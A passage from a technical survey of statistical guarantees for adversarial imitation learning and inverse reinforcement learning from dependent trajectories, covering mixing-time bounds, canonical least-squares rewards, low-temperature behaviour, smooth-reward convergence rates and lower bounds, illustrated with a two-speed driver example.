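The second kind is a neural network with D layers, each at most d units wide, whose weight matrices never lengthen a vector. A change in one layer then passes through the later layers without growing, so one can cover each matrix separately and add up the errors. In place of q the bound has d²D, which is roughly the number of weights:

√( d²D log(D √(d nT/ζ)) / (nT/ζ) ).

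The constants matter more than they appear to in these formulas. Suppose rewards between −1 and 1 are linear in ten features, and use the 442 blocks of 113 steps that the example leaves in each half. The constants in the proof then give a bound of about 15, although two policies can differ in average reward by at most 2. A plain union bound over a cover of the same class, with the same blocks, gives about 1.1.

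### What a small distance certifies

If the reward-class distance is small and the expert's true reward is in R, the learned policy earns nearly the expert's long-run average under that reward, whichever member of R it is. A small distance gives no such guarantee for the reward that GAIL learns. Once the learner matches the expert, every reward in R gives both the same average, so they all attain the maximum and the final reward is arbitrary.

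The two-speed driver example shows what the learned reward represents before that point. The expert goes fast 80% of the time on a clear road and 50% of the time in dense traffic. One learner chooses its speed by coin toss every minute. Another does the same only on a clear road, and always goes fast in dense traffic. The table gives the long-run share of minutes that each spends in each combination of road condition and speed.

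| Driver | Clear, fast | Clear, slow | Dense, fast | Dense, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fast in traffic | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0 |

Let R contain every reward between −1 and 1. The reward that best separates the expert from the coin-tosser is +1 on clear-and-fast, the only combination where the expert spends more time, and −1 elsewhere. Against the driver who is fast in traffic, the best reward is also +1 on dense-and-slow. The learned reward for driving slowly in traffic has switched sign even though the expert is the same, because it depends on how the expert differs from the current learner.

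With this class, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two rows, which is 0.5 for the coin-tosser and 0.75 for the driver who is fast in traffic. If R is restricted to rewards that depend only on the road, the coin-tosser is at distance 0.25, because that driver has a clear road only half of the time. The driver who is fast in traffic has a clear road 62.5% of the time, as the expert does, and is at distance zero. The smaller class therefore ranks the two learners in the opposite order, and more data would not correct this.

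A class that contains every bounded reward avoids this failure but needs far more data. On k state-action pairs, the largest difference always occurs at one of the 2^k rewards whose values are all +1 or −1. The logarithm of this count is proportional to k, so the number of blocks must grow in proportion to k. With 442 blocks, the union bound on the excess distance is about 0.35 for four pairs, and beyond roughly 310 pairs it exceeds 2 and is vacuous. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that R must be diverse enough to tell policies apart and small enough for recorded averages to be reliable.

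Xu, Li and Yu (2020) quantify the first half of that trade-off in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Suppose the true reward is outside R but equals a constant plus a weighted sum of rewards in R. Their compatible coefficient is the smallest possible sum of the absolute weights, and the learner's loss in discounted value is at most this coefficient times the distance, divided by 1 − γ. A richer class has larger estimation error but a smaller coefficient. If R contains only constants, the distance is always zero and no coefficient exists for any non-constant reward.

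The coefficient also depends on which of the expert's possible rewards we treat as the true one. Let each reward in R be 1 or −1 on one of the driver's four pairs and 0 on the others. The reward log π, with f = 0, then has a coefficient of 1.39, and the shaped reward with f = (5, 0) has a coefficient of 5.95. Shaping does not change the difference in value between two policies, so the smaller coefficient is valid for both rewards.

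Experiments give some support for an intermediate class size. On simulated locomotion tasks, Xu, Li and Yu penalised the gradient of the learned reward, which in effect restricts the class to smoother functions. Penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 gave better policies than a weight of 10 or no penalty. However, they used only three random seeds per setting, and a gradient penalty also makes training more stable, so generalisation may not fully explain the result.

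### Optimisation, and what the experiments test

The theorem requires a policy whose distance to the record is within ε of the smallest possible. Chen and colleagues don't prove that their optimisation method finds one. For rewards linear in fixed features, with extra penalties on the policy and the reward, they prove that alternating stochastic gradient steps approach a stationary point. Small changes from such a point bring no first-order improvement, but a distant policy may be much better.

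Others soon narrowed this gap. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence to a global optimum for two-layer networks, measured in the same reward-class distance. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of iterations. The proof assumes that the expert's state-action pairs are drawn directly from the discounted distribution of visits. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) allows dependent samples but requires the chain to approach its stationary distribution at a geometric rate under every policy the learner might try. But the algorithm draws new expert data at every reward update, so mixing affects the accuracy of each gradient, and the result does not bound the error from a fixed set of demonstrations.

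Chen and colleagues' experiments also belong with the optimisation theory, which is how the paper presents them. The tasks are Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), MountainCar (rocking a car out of a valley) and Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop). For each task they trained an expert with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, recorded 500 trajectories, and ran GAIL five times per setting. Updating the reward once per iteration worked about as well as updating it ten times. A neural-network reward slightly outperformed one with fixed random features, but its training was less stable and slower to converge.

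None of these comparisons varies the mixing rate, the number of demonstrations or their length, so they provide no evidence for or against the factor ζ. One could test it by holding nT fixed and making the expert's chain more persistent. The neural-network bound also could not have covered these runs, because the reward network had more weights than the demonstrations had state-action pairs. There were 524,288 weights between its hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, and the demonstrations would have contained fewer pairs than that even if every episode had lasted 1,000 steps.

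### Later bounds that keep the mixing time

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, also learns from one dependent trajectory, but with a much simpler reward: 1 for every state-action pair that the expert visited and 0 for every other. The learner solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with this fixed reward, and no adversary is necessary. For a deterministic expert on a finite state space S, the total variation distance between the long-run state-action distributions of learner and expert is at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of recorded steps reaches

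max{ 800|S|, 450 log(2/δ) } × τ_mix³ / η².

This bound is in total variation, so it holds simultaneously for all bounded rewards, the richest possible class. It depends on the number of states instead of the log covering number.

Of the three factors of τ_mix in the required sample size, one comes from estimating the expert's long-run distribution from dependent data. The other two come from deployment. Each departure from the expert's behaviour can lose the learner about 4τ_mix steps' worth of reward before the chain recovers, so the departure rate must be about 4τ_mix times smaller than η. The required sample size scales with the inverse square of that rate, which gives the two factors.

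The result is again very loose in small cases. For a driver who always goes fast, the mixing time is 2 minutes, and with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula requires a record of 1.3 million minutes, or about two and a half years. Yet one clear minute and one dense minute are enough to determine this driver's policy completely. The method also requires the expert to be deterministic. A single fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the reduction cannot reproduce an expert who randomises, as every entropy-regularised expert does.

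### Bounds that count whole demonstrations

Most later theoretical papers use fixed-length episodes or discounted rewards and no longer mention mixing. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization and Distributional Update for Mimicking Observations with Adequate Exploration*, adapt Chen and colleagues' distance to demonstrations that record states without actions. Their bound has Rademacher terms for n samples but no term for dependence. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also aims to perform well under every reward in a class, but drops the assumption that the learner can represent the expert policy. When it cannot, the infimum in Chen and colleagues' theorem is above zero.

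A bound that counts whole demonstrations can still reflect the extra information in long ones. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, scale rewards so that the total over an episode lies between 0 and 1, and let σ_E² be the variance of that total under the expert. The leading term in the number of demonstrations needed for a gap of ε is σ_E² log|R|/ε². The variance of a total already includes every correlation between steps. If the reward is the share of clear minutes in a 200-minute drive, and the two-speed driver starts from the long-run distribution, σ_E² is about 0.0037, while a total between 0 and 1 could have a variance as high as 0.25. Fast mixing reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly 70 in this case. The theorem does not assume mixing, so it also covers processes that never mix, which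 have a larger σ_E².

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order σ_E²/ε² on the number of demonstrations, so in the worst case the 1/√n rate is not an artefact of the blocking or covering-number arguments. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that, in discounted problems with a linear structure, the amount of expert data must also grow at least like 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), even if the learner knows the dynamics.

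*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gives a faster rate for a different objective, which penalises the squared reward and the policy's divergence from a reference policy. With N independent demonstrations and K episodes of the learner's own experience, the error in this objective is of order 1/N + 1/K, up to logarithms, even for experts who randomise. This does not contradict the lower bounds. With no policy penalty and no other limit on the reward, the best penalised reward is proportional to the relative difference between the expert's and the learner's visits, so the objective grows with the square of that difference. An error of 1/N in the objective is therefore compatible with one of 1/√N in the reward-class distance. The policy penalty also pulls the solution towards the reference policy, so with fixed penalties the solution need not converge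 to the expert's policy.

For a finite problem without these penalties, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a bound whose statistical part is of order H√(|S||A|/N), up to logarithms, where |A| is the number of actions. Divided by the H steps of an episode, this part does not fall as demonstrations get longer. The mixing assumption allows Chen and colleagues' bound to do so. The 2026 paper is mainly about how to initialise training. With a cloned policy and a random initial reward, the error in the reward dominates early training. Since the logarithm of the expert policy is a shaped version of the true reward, a single round of behavioural cloning can supply both the initial policy and a suitable initial reward.

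## One long trajectory: from estimated policy to reward

Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover the learned reward, but Belomestny and colleagues bound its error from a single trajectory with no resets. The proof in their first version, from December 2025, covered only trajectories that start in the chain's long-run distribution. A later revision, with Artemy Rubtsov as a fourth author, allows other starting points.

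### Two steps from record to reward

The data are N consecutive state-action pairs (S_1, A_1), …, (S_N, A_N) from a chain with mixing time τ_mix. The first step estimates the expert policy. From a class of candidates, the learner picks the policy π̂ that minimises

−(1/N) Σ_t log π(A_t|S_t) + pen(π),

where pen(π) is a non-negative penalty, for instance on complicated policies. Without the penalty this is maximum likelihood, the usual form of behavioural cloning. It requires no knowledge of how actions affect states.

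The second step turns π̂ into a reward. Every reward that explains π̂ has the form λ log π̂(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s')|s,a], so choosing a reward means choosing f. Belomestny and colleagues choose the f that minimises the reward's mean square. This is a least-squares problem that depends on λ, γ, the transition probabilities and the long-run distribution of the expert's state-action pairs. The theorem assumes the learner can solve it exactly, but solving it from the recorded trajectory alone adds further errors.

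### One reward out of many

The shaping term for a function f of the state is Ψf(s,a) = f(s) − γ E[f(s')|s,a], and ‖g‖ is the root mean square of a function g under the expert's long-run distribution. Let π* be the expert policy and r* = λ log π*. The canonical reward R_LS is r* + Ψf, with f chosen to minimise ‖r* + Ψf‖.

This defines a single reward only if the minimum exists and is unique. Both facts follow from the inequality

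‖Ψf‖ ≥ (1 − γ) ‖f‖.

The proof starts from the fact that ‖Ψf‖ is at least ‖f‖ minus γ times the root mean square of E[f(s')|s,a]. Taking a conditional expectation cannot increase a mean square, so this root mean square is at most that of f(s'). Under the long-run distribution, the next state is distributed like the current one, so f(s') and f(s) have the same mean square, and the inequality follows.

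The functions Ψf form a linear subspace. The inequality ensures that this subspace is closed, because f_n converges whenever Ψf_n does. A closed subspace has exactly one point nearest to −r*. Only one f produces that point, since the difference h between two such functions would satisfy Ψh = 0 and hence ‖h‖ = 0. R_LS is r* minus its orthogonal projection onto the subspace.

The argument depends on weighting the squares by the expert's long-run distribution. In the first version, the user could choose other weights, so the theory had to assume that the least-squares problem has a unique solution, and the error bound contained an extra factor equal to the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

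Earlier papers had already used the smallest member of a family of equivalent rewards to represent the family. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) compares picking a representative to gauge fixing in physics, where a convention sets something that no measurement can determine, such as the zero of a voltage. *STARC* (2023) proves that the smallest member exists and is unique when size is measured by any weighted mean square, and uses this to measure how far apart two reward functions are. It also treats rewards as equivalent if they give the same expected reward but distribute it differently over the possible next states. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the equivalent rewards form a flat set and the representative is its point closest to zero.

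For the two-speed driver with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the minimising f is about 5.83 on a clear road and 5.55 on a dense one. The table compares the canonical reward with the shaped reward from the earlier example, f = (5, 0), and with the reward obtained by weighting all four pairs equally. All three rewards lead to the same driving on this road.

| Road and speed | Long-run share | Reward with f = (5, 0) | Canonical reward | Smallest reward with equal weights |
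|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, fast | 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.386 | 0.683 |
| Clear, slow | 0.125 | 1.141 | −0.899 | −0.441 |
| Dense, fast | 0.1875 | −2.943 | −0.265 | −0.252 |
| Dense, slow | 0.1875 | −1.143 | −0.164 | 0.010 |

The canonical reward is a chosen representative and need not resemble the driver's true reward. Suppose the true reward is the one with f = (5, 0), under which the driver dislikes speed. The canonical reward favours speed on a clear road. If speed stopped affecting the traffic ahead, the canonical reward would predict that the driver goes fast on clear stretches 78% of the time, when the true figure would be 40%. A longer record would not correct this error and would make the learner more certain of the 78%.

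The canonical reward also always averages zero over the expert's behaviour. A constant f changes every reward by the same amount, so the least-squares rule removes any overall level. We therefore cannot tell from the canonical reward whether the driver enjoys driving.

### The error bound, term by term

Let K(π) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to those of π, averaged over the expert's long-run distribution of states. Let Δ be the smallest value of K(π) + pen(π) over the class. The theorem assumes that every candidate gives every action a probability of at least p_min, that the log covering number of the class is at most D log(Λ/ε), and that N is at least 2τ_mix. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

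K(π̂) ≤ C (Δ + ℓ G τ_mix/N),

‖R̂ − R_LS‖² ≤ C λ² ℓ (Δ + ℓ G τ_mix/N),

where R̂ is the learned reward, C is a numerical constant, and

ℓ = log(1/p_min) + 2,

G = D log((1 + ΛN/τ_mix)/p_min) + log(√(2W_0)/δ).

The quantity W_0 measures how unusual the starting point is.

Dependence affects the bound mainly by reducing the effective sample size to N/τ_mix. The required trajectory length grows in proportion to the mixing time τ_mix and, up to logarithmic factors, to the class dimension D.

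The approximation error Δ is zero if the class contains the expert policy and the penalty on that policy is zero. Otherwise, the bound retains the term CΔ however long the trajectory is. A stronger penalty increases Δ, so the penalty on a good candidate must shrink like 1/N to preserve the 1/N rate.

When Δ is positive, the first version gives a sharper result, bounding K(π̂) − Δ by a constant times r + √(Δr), where r = ℓGτ_mix/N. If the class is fixed, the square-root term eventually dominates as N grows, and the bound falls only like 1/√N. The faster rate therefore requires a class that contains the expert policy or comes very close to it.

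The lower limit p_min applies only to the candidates, so the expert can violate it. If the driver goes fast on clear roads 99.9% of the time and no candidate does so more than 90% of the time, the theorem still holds, but the best candidate has a divergence of about 0.10 on clear roads. Lowering p_min to 0.001 removes this error and raises log(1/p_min) from 2.3 to 6.9. The limit appears only inside logarithms, so it is usually better to set it too low than too high.

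W_0 is the squared ratio of the starting distribution to the long-run distribution, averaged over the long-run distribution. It equals 1 for a chain that starts in its long-run distribution. If the trajectory starts at a fixed state-action pair, W_0 is 1 divided by that pair's long-run probability. A driver who starts slowly on a clear road has W_0 = 1/0.125 = 8, which adds 1.04 to G. Even starting at a pair that occurs once in a million steps adds only 6.9.

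A fixed start is a bigger problem in a continuous state space, where any single state has long-run probability zero, so W_0 is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The remedy is to discard the opening steps until the state's distribution has spread out enough for W_0 to be finite.

### Why the policy error falls like 1/N

The proof doesn't use blocks. It relies on a version of Bernstein's inequality for whole Markov chains, which Paulin proved in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (2012). Take a function g with variance v under the long-run distribution that never strays more than b from its mean. In the form that Belomestny and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recorded average of g differs from its long-run average by at most

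√(64 τ_mix v L/N) + 80 τ_mix b L/N, where L = log(√(2W_0)/δ).

For small v the first term is small, and the second falls like 1/N. Unlike the block bound, this bound counts every step of the record and subtracts no penalty for dependence from δ.

Paulin obtains this by spectral methods, which treat each step of the chain as a linear operator and bound how much of a function's variation remains after it. The driver's chain looks different when run backwards, and for such chains he measures mixing by a pseudo spectral gap. Let v_k be the largest share of any function's variance that we can explain by predicting its value k steps ahead from the present pair. The pseudo spectral gap is the largest value of (1 − v_k)/k over all k.

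For the driver, v_1 is 0.403 and v_2 is 0.109, so the gap is 0.597. Paulin proves that the gap is always at least 1/(2τ_mix), which here is 0.167. Belomestny and colleagues use the mixing time instead of the gap, which makes their theorem simpler, but its leading term requires 3.6 times as much data as necessary for this driver. Paulin also reports that his published 2015 proof for general state spaces relied on an incomplete argument, and he corrects it.

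To apply the inequality, let π̄ be the best candidate in the class and define g(s,a) = log(π̄(a|s)/π(a|s)) for each candidate π. By the same algebra as for independent data, with the penalties included, K(π̂) exceeds Δ by at most the difference between the long-run and recorded averages of g when π is the learned policy π̂.

That gap must be small for every candidate at once, because π̂ depends on the data. A change of η in a probability can change its logarithm by η/p_min. To approximate every g to accuracy ε, it is therefore enough to cover the policies to accuracy p_min ε, which takes at most (Λ/(p_min ε))^D policies. Choosing ε of order τ_mix/N makes the approximation error negligible and produces the term with D in G.

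With only a fixed upper limit on the variance of g, the result would still be a 1/√N rate. The decisive step is to show that g has little variance when π is close to the expert. The proof uses the inequality

E[(log(π*/π))²] ≤ ℓ K(π),

where the expectation is over the expert's states and actions. To derive it, fix a state and let x = π*(a|s)/π(a|s), which is at most 1/p_min. Averaged over the actions of π, the function x(log x)² gives the left-hand side in that state, and x log x − x + 1 gives the divergence. The ratio of the two functions is at most 2 for x below 1 and at most log x + 2 above it, so it never exceeds ℓ.

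For the coin-tosser, the mean squared log ratio is 0.215 and the divergence is 0.120. The first is 1.8 times the second, below the limit of 4.3 for p_min = 0.1.

This is the Bernstein condition from the theory for independent data. If the class contains the expert and there is no penalty, K(π̂) is at most a constant times √(r K(π̂)) + r, with r = ℓGτ_mix/N as before. Young's inequality, c√(rK) ≤ K/2 + c²r/2, lets us move half of K(π̂) to the left-hand side, so K(π̂) is at most a constant multiple of r. Dependence between samples multiplies the bound by τ_mix but doesn't change the exponent of N.

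We can compare this with the block bound for the driver and the 81 candidate policies. The table gives how many minutes each requires at δ = 0.05, for a record that starts in the long-run distribution. The first row is the excess risk of the coin-tosser.

| Excess risk to guarantee | Hoeffding with blocks | Bernstein for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 250,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.012 | 34 million | 1.65 million |

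At the first risk level, the better rate barely compensates for the large constants in the proof. At a tenth of that risk, the bound with the better rate requires about a twentieth of the data that the other bound requires.

### Why projection does not amplify the error

The remaining question is how an error in the policy affects the reward. Let r̂ = λ log π̂. The learned reward and the canonical one come from r̂ and r* by subtracting the orthogonal projection onto the same subspace. Their difference is therefore r̂ − r* with its own projection removed, and by Pythagoras's theorem this cannot be longer than r̂ − r* itself:

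‖R̂ − R_LS‖ ≤ ‖r̂ − r*‖.

The squared error ‖r̂ − r*‖² is λ² times the mean squared log ratio, so the inequality for squared log ratios bounds it by λ²ℓK(π̂). This bounds the right-hand side and gives the second line of the theorem.

The bound on the reward contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is unusual for a problem with long horizons. The inequality for Ψ allows the error in f to be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the error in r̂, but applying Ψ again to form the reward undoes this amplification.

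Suppose the learner wrongly concludes that the driver chooses actions by tossing a coin. Then r̂ is the same for every pair, so the learned canonical reward is zero everywhere. The error is 0.464 in r̂ and 0.440 in the reward, so projection reduces it slightly. The error in f, which is also the driver's value function, is much larger, at 1.21.

The general bound is looser than this. At a divergence of 0.120, it limits the reward error to at most 0.72, but a learner who reported zero everywhere would have an error of only 0.44, the root mean square of the canonical reward. At a divergence of 0.012, the limit falls to 0.23, which is better than reporting zero. With the constants above, reaching that divergence takes about three years of driving.

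All these errors are averages over the expert's behaviour. With a root mean square error of 0.23, the reward for driving slowly on a clear road, which takes up 12.5% of the time, could be wrong by as much as 0.65. For a pair that occurs once in 10,000 minutes, the error could be as large as 23. The theorem therefore gives only a weak bound on the reward in situations that the expert avoids, even though the expert's reasons for avoiding them may be the most interesting part of the reward.

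### What happens at low temperature

For a given policy, the temperature λ only sets the unit of the reward. Halving λ halves both the canonical reward and its error, so the factor λ² does not reduce the relative error at low temperatures. The more interesting case is an expert with fixed preferences who becomes less random.

Suppose that in every state the best and worst actions differ in value Q(s,a) by at most Γ. The softmax formula then gives each action a probability of at least

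p_min = 1/(1 + (|A| − 1) exp(Γ/λ)),

where |A| is the number of actions. The driver's two speeds differ by at most 1.39, so p_min is 0.2 at λ = 1. With the same difference at λ = 0.1, it is about one in a million.

For small λ, log(1/p_min) is close to Γ/λ. This logarithm enters the reward bound three times: through the variance of the log ratios, through the covering number, and again in the step from policy to reward. The statistical part of the squared reward error is then, up to constants,

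λ² × (Γ/λ)² × D(Γ/λ) × τ_mix/N = DΓ³ τ_mix/(λN).

So the bound grows as λ falls, despite the λ² in front. The approximate formula is accurate only when Γ/λ is much larger than log(ΛN/τ_mix). The table gives values of the full expression, without C and the term in δ, for two actions and ΛN/τ_mix = 10,000. Values are in units of DΓ²τ_mix/N, in which the approximate formula equals Γ/λ.

| Γ/λ | Theorem as stated | Covering action values instead |
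|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 109 |
| 7 | 27 | 20 |
| 20 | 35 | 16 |
| 100 | 114 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,013 | 17 |

At high temperatures λ² dominates, so the bound decreases as λ falls. It is lowest near Γ/λ = 7 and rises as λ falls further, eventually in proportion to 1/λ.

The last column shows that this rise comes from the proof. The general theorem covers action probabilities, and converting these to logarithms costs a factor of 1/p_min in accuracy. For softmax policies one can cover the action values Q(s,a) directly. Changing every value by at most η changes log π by at most 2η/λ, so an accuracy of λε/2 is enough. The covering term then grows like log(1/λ) instead of Γ/λ, and the statistical part is of order DΓ²τ_mix/N, up to logarithms. (The column assumes that the class of action values has log covering number D log(ΛΓ/η) at accuracy η.)

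Belomestny and colleagues already construct a cover of the action values for their neural-network class, but they convert it to a cover of the probabilities before applying the general theorem. They prove their convergence rate for smooth rewards with λ fixed, so it does not settle the low-temperature limit either.

Even the improved bound becomes less informative at low temperatures, because the reward shrinks towards zero while the error bound stays roughly constant. Since p(log p)² is at most 0.54 for any probability p, the mean square of r* is at most 0.54|A|λ², and that of the canonical reward is no larger. To guarantee a smaller error than an estimate of zero would have, N must grow at least like 1/λ² with the improved cover and 1/λ³ with the original one.

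A small absolute error in the reward can also change behaviour substantially, because behaviour depends on the reward divided by λ. At λ = 0.01, raising the reward for one action by 0.05 multiplies its odds by about 150 if the future consequences stay the same.

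## Convergence rates for smooth rewards

The general theorem for a single trajectory does not specify the class of candidate policies. A larger class lowers the approximation error Δ but has a larger dimension D. Belomestny and colleagues work out the best trade-off between Δ and D for continuous states, assuming that the expert's action values vary smoothly with the state.

Suppose the observer of the two-speed driver records d measurements each minute, such as the distance to the car in front and its speed, instead of only "clear" or "dense". If each measurement is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a state is a point in a d-dimensional cube. The theorem requires each action value Q(s,a) to have smoothness ν as a function of s, with a constant κ that limits the size of Q and its derivatives. For ν = 2, the first derivatives must exist and change by at most κ times the distance moved. As before,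 the best and worst actions in a state differ in value by at most Γ.

The candidates are policies computed by neural networks of a suitable size. For a long enough record, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖R̂ − R_LS‖² ≤ C κ^(2d/(d+2ν)) (λ²|A|τ_mix/N)^(2ν/(d+2ν)) log^c N + C λ² (τ_mix/N) log(√(2W_0)/δ),

where C and c do not depend on N. The second term falls faster than the first, so in a long record the confidence level and the starting point hardly matter.

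The smoothness assumption applies to action values, which depend on the dynamics as well as the reward. A smooth reward gives smooth action values if the transition probabilities also vary smoothly with the state. But if a car starts to skid once the road is wet enough, the value of driving fast can jump at that point even though the reward does not.

### Balancing approximation against network size

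The exponent comes from the size of the network needed to approximate a smooth function. If we divide the cube into J equal cells, each has sides of length J^(−1/d). Within a cell, a polynomial can match a function of smoothness ν to within about κ times the side length to the power ν, or κJ^(−ν/d). Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, showed that a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) can do equally well with about J log J nonzero weights, all between −1 and 1. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear, but with a depth of order log J it can approximate smooth functions closely.

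Reaching an accuracy of κε therefore takes about ε^(−d/ν) nonzero weights per action, up to logarithmic factors. This count times |A| acts as the dimension D. To turn network outputs into policies, Belomestny and colleagues subtract the smallest output in each state, cap the results at Γ, and apply a softmax. The cap keeps every action's probability at or above p_min.

Next, we bound how much errors in the action values change the policy. If no action value is wrong by more than η, the divergence from the expert's action probabilities is at most η²/(2λ²). The bound is quadratic in η because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the correct values. For the driver on a clear road with λ = 1, the coin-tosser's action values are wrong by 0.69 for each speed, after we subtract the error common to both. The bound is then 0.24, and the actual divergence is 0.19.

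So the approximation error Δ is of order κ²ε²/λ², and the statistical error is of order |A|ε^(−d/ν)τ_mix/N. A smaller ε reduces the first and increases the second. Setting them equal gives

ε = (λ²|A|τ_mix/(κ²N))^(ν/(d+2ν)).

The squared reward error is λ² times the policy error, so it is of order κ²ε². Substituting ε gives the first term of the theorem. If the divergence grew linearly with the error in the action values, the same calculation would give an exponent of ν/(d+ν), which is 1/3 instead of 1/2 for ν = 2 and d = 4.

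With a factor that the proof drops restored, the bound again rises like 1/λ at low temperatures, although the λ² inside the bracket seems to make the error smaller there. The theorem states that its constants do not depend on λ, but the proof holds λ fixed and drops the general theorem's factor ℓ, which is close to Γ/λ at low temperatures. Restoring ℓ changes the λ² in the bracket to λ²ℓ², which tends to Γ², and puts another ℓ in front, which produces the 1/λ growth.

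The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best network in the class exactly. Because the class limits the number of nonzero weights, this means searching over every possible set of connections, which is not how networks are trained in practice. In Schmidt-Hieber's regression setting, the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible loss directly affects the error, and a network attains the optimal rate only if that gap is small. The sparsity limit may be unnecessary. Brown (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data*, places no sparsity restrictions or bounds on the weights and still obtains the standard rate for independent data, up to logarithmic factors, under exponential mixing. His results include logistic regression, which is equivalent to behavioural cloning with two actions.

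### Four measurements or twenty

The exponent 2ν/(d+2ν) depends only on the ratio of ν to d. The table gives the factor (τ_mix/N)^(2ν/(d+2ν)) for an effective sample size N/τ_mix of 2,000.

| Measurements d | Smoothness ν | Exponent | Factor at N/τ_mix = 2,000 | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.08 | 8 times as much |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.02 | 4 times as much |
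| 20 | 1 | 1/11 | 0.50 | 2,048 times as much |
| 20 | 2 | 1/6 | 0.28 | 64 times as much |
| 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 0.02 | 4 times as much |

If the driver's mixing time were still 3 minutes, an effective sample size of 2,000 would require 100 hours of driving. With ν = 2, halving the squared error would mean increasing the driving time to 400 hours for four measurements and 6,400 hours for twenty.

Apart from the logarithm, N and τ_mix appear only as N/τ_mix, so doubling τ_mix doubles the data needed to reach a given error in any dimension. For ν = 2 and a fixed N, doubling τ_mix raises the squared error by 41% when d = 4 and by 12% when d = 20.

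This holds only if the learner knows the mixing time, since the best network size depends on it. If the learner ignores dependence and chooses the size as if τ_mix were 1, the network is too large and the statistical error exceeds the approximation error by a factor of τ_mix. For d = 20, ν = 2 and a mixing time of 100 steps, dependence then multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 2.2, and doubling τ_mix requires 64 times as much data to keep the same bound. The recommended size also depends on ν, κ and λ, which an observer would rarely know.

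The factors in the table show how the error scales, but the proven bound is far larger than these factors. With κ = 1, d = 4 and ν = 2, the proof allows about 1.2 trillion nonzero weights per action even for the coarsest network in the proof, whose error can be as large as the action values. The bound is vacuous at an effective sample size of 2,000.

The slow rate for twenty measurements has a different cause, which better constants would not remove. Schmidt-Hieber notes that smoothness alone gives extremely slow rates in high dimensions, even with the huge datasets common in deep learning. He instead assumes that the unknown function is a composition of functions of a few variables each, so the exponent depends on how many variables those functions take and not on d. If the driver's action values were sums of twenty functions, one for each measurement, the exponent for ν = 2 would be 4/5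 and the factor would be 0.002 instead of 0.28. Kengne and Wade (2026), in *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle*, prove rates for such functions from dependent regression data. With Gaussian noise, these rates match known lower bounds up to a logarithmic factor.

Belomestny and colleagues use only smoothness. Assuming that the reward is a sum of functions of single measurements is not enough to add this kind of structure to IRL, because the action values also include the future, where the dynamics and the softmax combine the measurements.

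### A lower bound from hidden bumps

To find out whether a better method could improve the exponent, Belomestny and colleagues construct a family of experts who are hard to tell apart. They place about h^(−d) separate bumps of width about h in the cube. Smoothness limits the height of each bump to about κh^ν. They group the actions into pairs and assign a switch to each combination of bump and pair. When the switch is on, the bump raises the value of one action in the pair and lowers the value of the other by the same amount. For the driver, a bump is a small range of road conditions in which the preference for speed is slightly stronger than elsewhere.

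Consider two experts who differ in a single switch. The road responds to both in the same way, so the transition probabilities cancel from the likelihood ratio of a trajectory. What remains is a sum over steps of the expected divergence between the two experts' action probabilities. A step contributes only if the state lies within the bump, which has probability of order h^d. The contribution is then about κ²h^(2ν)/λ², multiplied by the chance of about 1/|A| that the expert picks one of the two affected actions. Over N steps the divergence is of order

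Nκ²h^(2ν+d)/(|A|λ²).

Now choose h so that this total is at most 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence, the two trajectory distributions are within 1/4 of each other. Anyone who guesses the switch from the record is therefore wrong at least 3/8 of the time, averaged over its two positions. Each wrong guess adds about κ²h^(2ν+d)/|A| to the squared error of the reward. There are about |A|h^(−d)/2 switches, so the total error is of order κ²h^(2ν). (Statisticians call this argument Assouad's method.) With the chosen h, every estimator has an expected squared error of at least

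c κ^(2d/(d+2ν)) (λ²|A|/N)^(2ν/(d+2ν))

for some expert in the family, where c is a positive constant.

Estimating the reward gets harder as the dimension d grows. For example, with two actions, κ = λ = 1, ν = 2 and N = 2,000, and ignoring constants, d = 4 gives about 32 bumps of height 0.18, and the trajectory visits each about 63 times. With d = 20 there are about 316 bumps of height 0.56, and the trajectory visits each only about six times, which is too few choices between fast and slow to reveal even a fairly strong preference.

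The argument works only if the bumps are low compared with the temperature, so N must be at least of order |A|(κ/λ)^(d/ν). N must also be at least of order |A|(λ/κ)², which matters at high temperatures. For κ/λ = 10 and ν = 2, the first requirement is about 100|A| steps when d = 4 and 10¹⁰|A| steps when d = 20. In high dimensions, therefore, no realistic record is long enough for the lower bound to apply to a fairly decisive expert.

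### Where the two bounds differ

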